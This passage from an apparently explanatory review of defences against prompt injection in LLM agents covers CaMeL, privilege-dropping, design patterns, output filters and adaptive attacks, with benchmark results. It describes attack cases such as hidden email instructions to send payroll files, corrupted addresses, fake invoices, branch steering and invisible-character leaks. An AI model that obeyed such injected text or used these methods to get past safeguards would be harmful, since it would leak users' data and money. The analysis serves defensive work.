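The results should include how many attempts each success took, because a shield that raises the typical number from 14 to several hundred would be useful even if it eventually failed. The cases should include attacks that set a new task and attacks that corrupt the answer to the user's own task. Eighty cases would be enough to show a drop from 95% to 80%, but not a drop from 95% to 90%.

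A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one. If informed attackers broke the shields as often and as quickly as they broke the sandwich, developers would have little reason to prefer attack wording to plain repetition in a product that faces determined attackers. If the shields held, that would show only that these attackers had failed, and someone would have to repeat the test with better ones.

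## Can the repair be moved outside the model's text?

Even a shield prompt that passed such a test would rely on the model to follow the right instructions. Another approach assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and uses ordinary code to limit what it can do afterwards. If this works, the protection no longer depends on the attacker's wording, just as a parameterised query blocks SQL injection whatever the attacker types.

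### A stranger's email

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can read email, search the company's files and send files to people. A stranger sends the worker an email with a hidden instruction to send back the payroll folder. When the worker asks for a summary of the new mail, the assistant's model may obey the instruction.

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. The company wouldn't let a stranger send its files, so a model that has read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to send them either. The program can enforce this by disabling the file-sending tool as soon as it adds the email to the prompt. The model may still produce a request to send the payroll folder, but the program won't carry it out.

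The program only has to check where the text came from, not whether it contains an attack, so it treats an honest message the same way as an attack. If a customer writes to ask for a price list, the assistant can't send one.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the rule to a model of data integrity that Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data can no longer authorise important actions. The paper also borrows the "reference monitor" from Anderson's 1972 study, which questioned the value of tiger teams. A reference monitor is code that checks every action, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough for people to verify. It has to check every action because, if the assistant loses its file-sending tool but can still create a public link to a folder, the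 stranger can get the payroll that way.

### How CaMeL works

The assistant could safely send the price list if it decided what to do before reading the customer's email. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built the CaMeL system on this idea and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

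First, a "privileged" model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, with one line to fetch the email, one to find the address and one to send the reminder.

An interpreter then runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under a name, such as `email`. The privileged model can refer to the email by that name but never receives its contents, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

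Something still has to read the email to find the address. The interpreter gives this job to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must answer in the form of an email address.

The interpreter tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the email, including the address, inherits the email's tag.

Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it checks the tags against a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out; otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

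Willison's 2023 proposal had the two models but not the tags, and Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in it. In their example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, describes the same limit. An injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. CaMeL's tags deal with this case because the interpreter can use them to trace the address to the notes.

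Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded, but CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

### The cost in completed tasks

Losing seven percentage points would be a small loss for that much security, but other researchers have found a much larger one. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL, with its developers' own code and policies, on 57 AgentDojo tasks. They also attacked it with a program that rewrites its injections over six rounds.

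| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

(The first two columns count tasks with no attack present.)

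CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on all five models, but assistants using it completed only a quarter of their tasks, which is too few to be much use. The tradeoff looks worst for Claude-Haiku-4.5, which resisted almost all of these attacks without CaMeL, though a stronger attacker might change that.

Some of the loss comes from the security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes half as many AgentDojo banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off.

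The rest comes from having to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents that each ran CaMeL with no policies. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the success rate still fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and most of the failures happened because of this early commitment. If an ordinary agent opens a file and finds that the figures are in another one, it can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that possibility.

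This part of the penalty seems to shrink as models improve. The two strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points.

### Six designs for an agent

A developer doesn't have to adopt all of CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can be reliably safe, so each design gives up some of the agent's freedom.

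| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any data | Change the details of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
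| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and a model with tools uses the results without seeing them | Corrupt the results |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context-minimization | The program deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the wording of the reply |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce for screening CVs. The recruiter could have a separate model read each CV and return only a number from one to ten. A dishonest candidate could still raise their own score, but couldn't lower a rival's or make the system email out the applicant database. The recruiter might interview the wrong person, which is a much smaller problem.

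They also think a fixed plan would rarely make an email assistant less useful, because a stranger's message shouldn't determine what the assistant does. That seems too optimistic, since people do ask assistants to read an email and add any meeting invitation in it to their calendar. One AgentDojo user asks the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list, which lets whoever can edit the page choose the actions.

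Requests that leave the choice of action to outside text are also the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues found that a static attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% when the user spelled out the whole task. The 87.5% figure comes from only 24 cases, but the gap was similar for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

### Checking what comes out

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and check its output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) compared this with other common defences. The researchers put three secret codes in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, and had another copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to improve its next attempts. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000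 attacks.

With no defence, the model soon revealed its whole system prompt. The defences worked for a while, then most failed suddenly. The attacker obtained all or nearly all of the secret material after 39 rounds against a filter on incoming messages, 49 against a warning in the prompt, 84 against markers around the user's text, 247 against labels that ranked the developer's text above the user's, and 277 against a version of the sandwich defence. With the sandwich defence, the model had leaked only a fragment after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made the defence look excellent.

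The output check was ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but it also describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

This perfect score was close to guaranteed, because the check and the program that counted leaks both looked for exact text. If the model had spelled a code backwards, the check would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest adding a check for meaning.

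The task was also unusually easy to defend. The developer knew the three secrets in advance, whereas nobody can list every private fact in a person's email. The attackers typed directly to the model, so the test included no poisoned documents. It also included no agent that could do harm without revealing anything.

The study's claim that every defence relying on the model broke also needs some qualification. With all the defences except the output check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something. But the most successful scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counted for 0.30, so no secret leaked in full.

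Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. Their best advice, which doesn't depend on the experiment, is that developers should keep secrets out of prompts, because a model can't reveal a password it never received.

### Attackers who adapt to the rules

The sandwich defence had looked strong until attackers adapted to it, and the same could happen to defences outside the model. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, but none of this kind. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that confidence in defences outside the model was premature because the evidence came mostly from static attacks. Some developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own systems, but nobody had independently run the same test on all of them.

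In one proposed test, the attacker would know the policy and could try rewriting injections to get past it, disguising where text came from, persuading the user to approve a harmful action, or looking for indirect leaks. Researchers would measure the attack success rate, the tasks completed, the extra computation, and how often the system asks the user for approval, since people who get too many requests stop reading them.

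Their first run covered a small part of this plan. They tested Progent, a system in which a model writes rules about which tools an agent may use and ordinary code enforces them. The model can also loosen the rules during a task, so the adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that the rules ought to allow. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the success rates are averages over three runs.

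| AgentDojo tasks | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, but the adaptive attack was a poor test of it. That attack did worse on average than the static one, and the researchers suspect that the disguise made the agent less likely to follow the injection. The workspace tasks provide no evidence about Progent, since the attacks failed there even without a defence. Each group contained only eight user tasks.

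Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, but they call the result preliminary.

Ma and colleagues ran a broader test, covering ten defences and five models. Their attacker doesn't know which defence it faces and learns only how often each injection works. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, from 0% to 28.0%. Against DRIFT, which uses a model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, the rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. The rate barely changed against Progent (8.2% to 7.7%) and stayed at zero against CaMeL.

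This is the best evidence so far that enforcement in code resists an adaptive attacker better than a model's judgement does. But six rounds of rewriting is a modest effort, and the attacker didn't know the policies. The full test that Narisetty and colleagues proposed would be much harder.

*INFUSE* (October 2026) reports a less encouraging result from testing Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that control a computer by typing commands. Across five models, neither system reduced successful attacks by more than chance could explain. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations of the two systems, but it still shows that a developer can copy the principle and get very little protection. Command lines may be especially difficult because one command can do many things, so the rules have to be far more detailed than a rule about who may receive an email.

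### Closing a gap in code

Red teams are at least as useful for testing rules enforced by code as they are for testing prompts and training. When an attack gets past such a rule, the developer can find the missing check and add it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, summarised them, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

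The recruiter's web developer made the same mistake by pasting a visitor's surname into a database command, and the repair is similar. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The agent can still pass on the summary, but only as data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planning model.

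They then ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none after the repair. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so the zero alone isn't strong evidence for the repair. It is more persuasive that every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used this one gap, and that the new rule closes it whatever the attacker writes.

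Garby and colleagues found two further gaps by studying how CaMeL tracks data. In one, a program changes a value only if a secret meets some condition. When it doesn't, the interpreter skips the line that changes the value and so doesn't tag the value as secret, even though the unchanged value reveals something about the secret. The other gap is in the code that restarts CaMeL after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one small fact about the secret, so an attacker who can cause enough attempts can piece together the whole secret.

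Garby and colleagues built a new system instead of patching CaMeL. It tracks data differently, and they used a computer to check a proof that its tracking has no such holes. This is roughly what Schell wanted from a security kernel. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, only two of 1,296 attacks on the system succeeded. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks off, so strict enforcement may not have to halve an agent's usefulness. The repair to the three agents still uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the first gap too.

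### Writing the rules, and harm within them

A proof that code enforces a policy doesn't show that the policy is right. Somebody also has to write the policy, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's main limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits to having trouble with such policies and is nervous about any system in which ordinary users have to think about them.

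The rules also don't transfer easily from one product to another. AgentDyn is a set of more open-ended tasks, including shopping and work on software projects. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL would have needed extensive new policies. They ran Progent, using rules that a model writes automatically, and the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. On AgentDojo, Progent had lowered the same model's score by only a few points.

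When a policy can't settle a case, the usual answer is to ask the user. But people who have to approve every email soon do so without looking, and even a careful user can miss things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could make an assistant hide private information in a reply using invisible characters.

An attacker may also be able to do harm without breaking any rule. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which something like a fake button on a web page misleads the agent into taking a dangerous path that its own plan allows. The researchers tried having the agent check what it sees in more than one way, but this brings back the need to judge whether something on the page is genuine.

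Sometimes the harm is only in the text the model writes. If an injection makes the assistant's summary of a contract misleading, there is no tool call to block, and CaMeL doesn't try to prevent this kind of attack.

Paying bills combines several of these problems. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The program that Ma and colleagues used against PIGuard wrote an injection that looked like an ordinary part of the bill, with a small fee and a new account number, and the agent paid the attacker. A rule that allows payments only to known accounts would prevent this, but it would also stop the user from paying any new supplier. If the system asks for approval instead, the user has to spot the false invoice, and people already missed false invoices before AI assistants existed.
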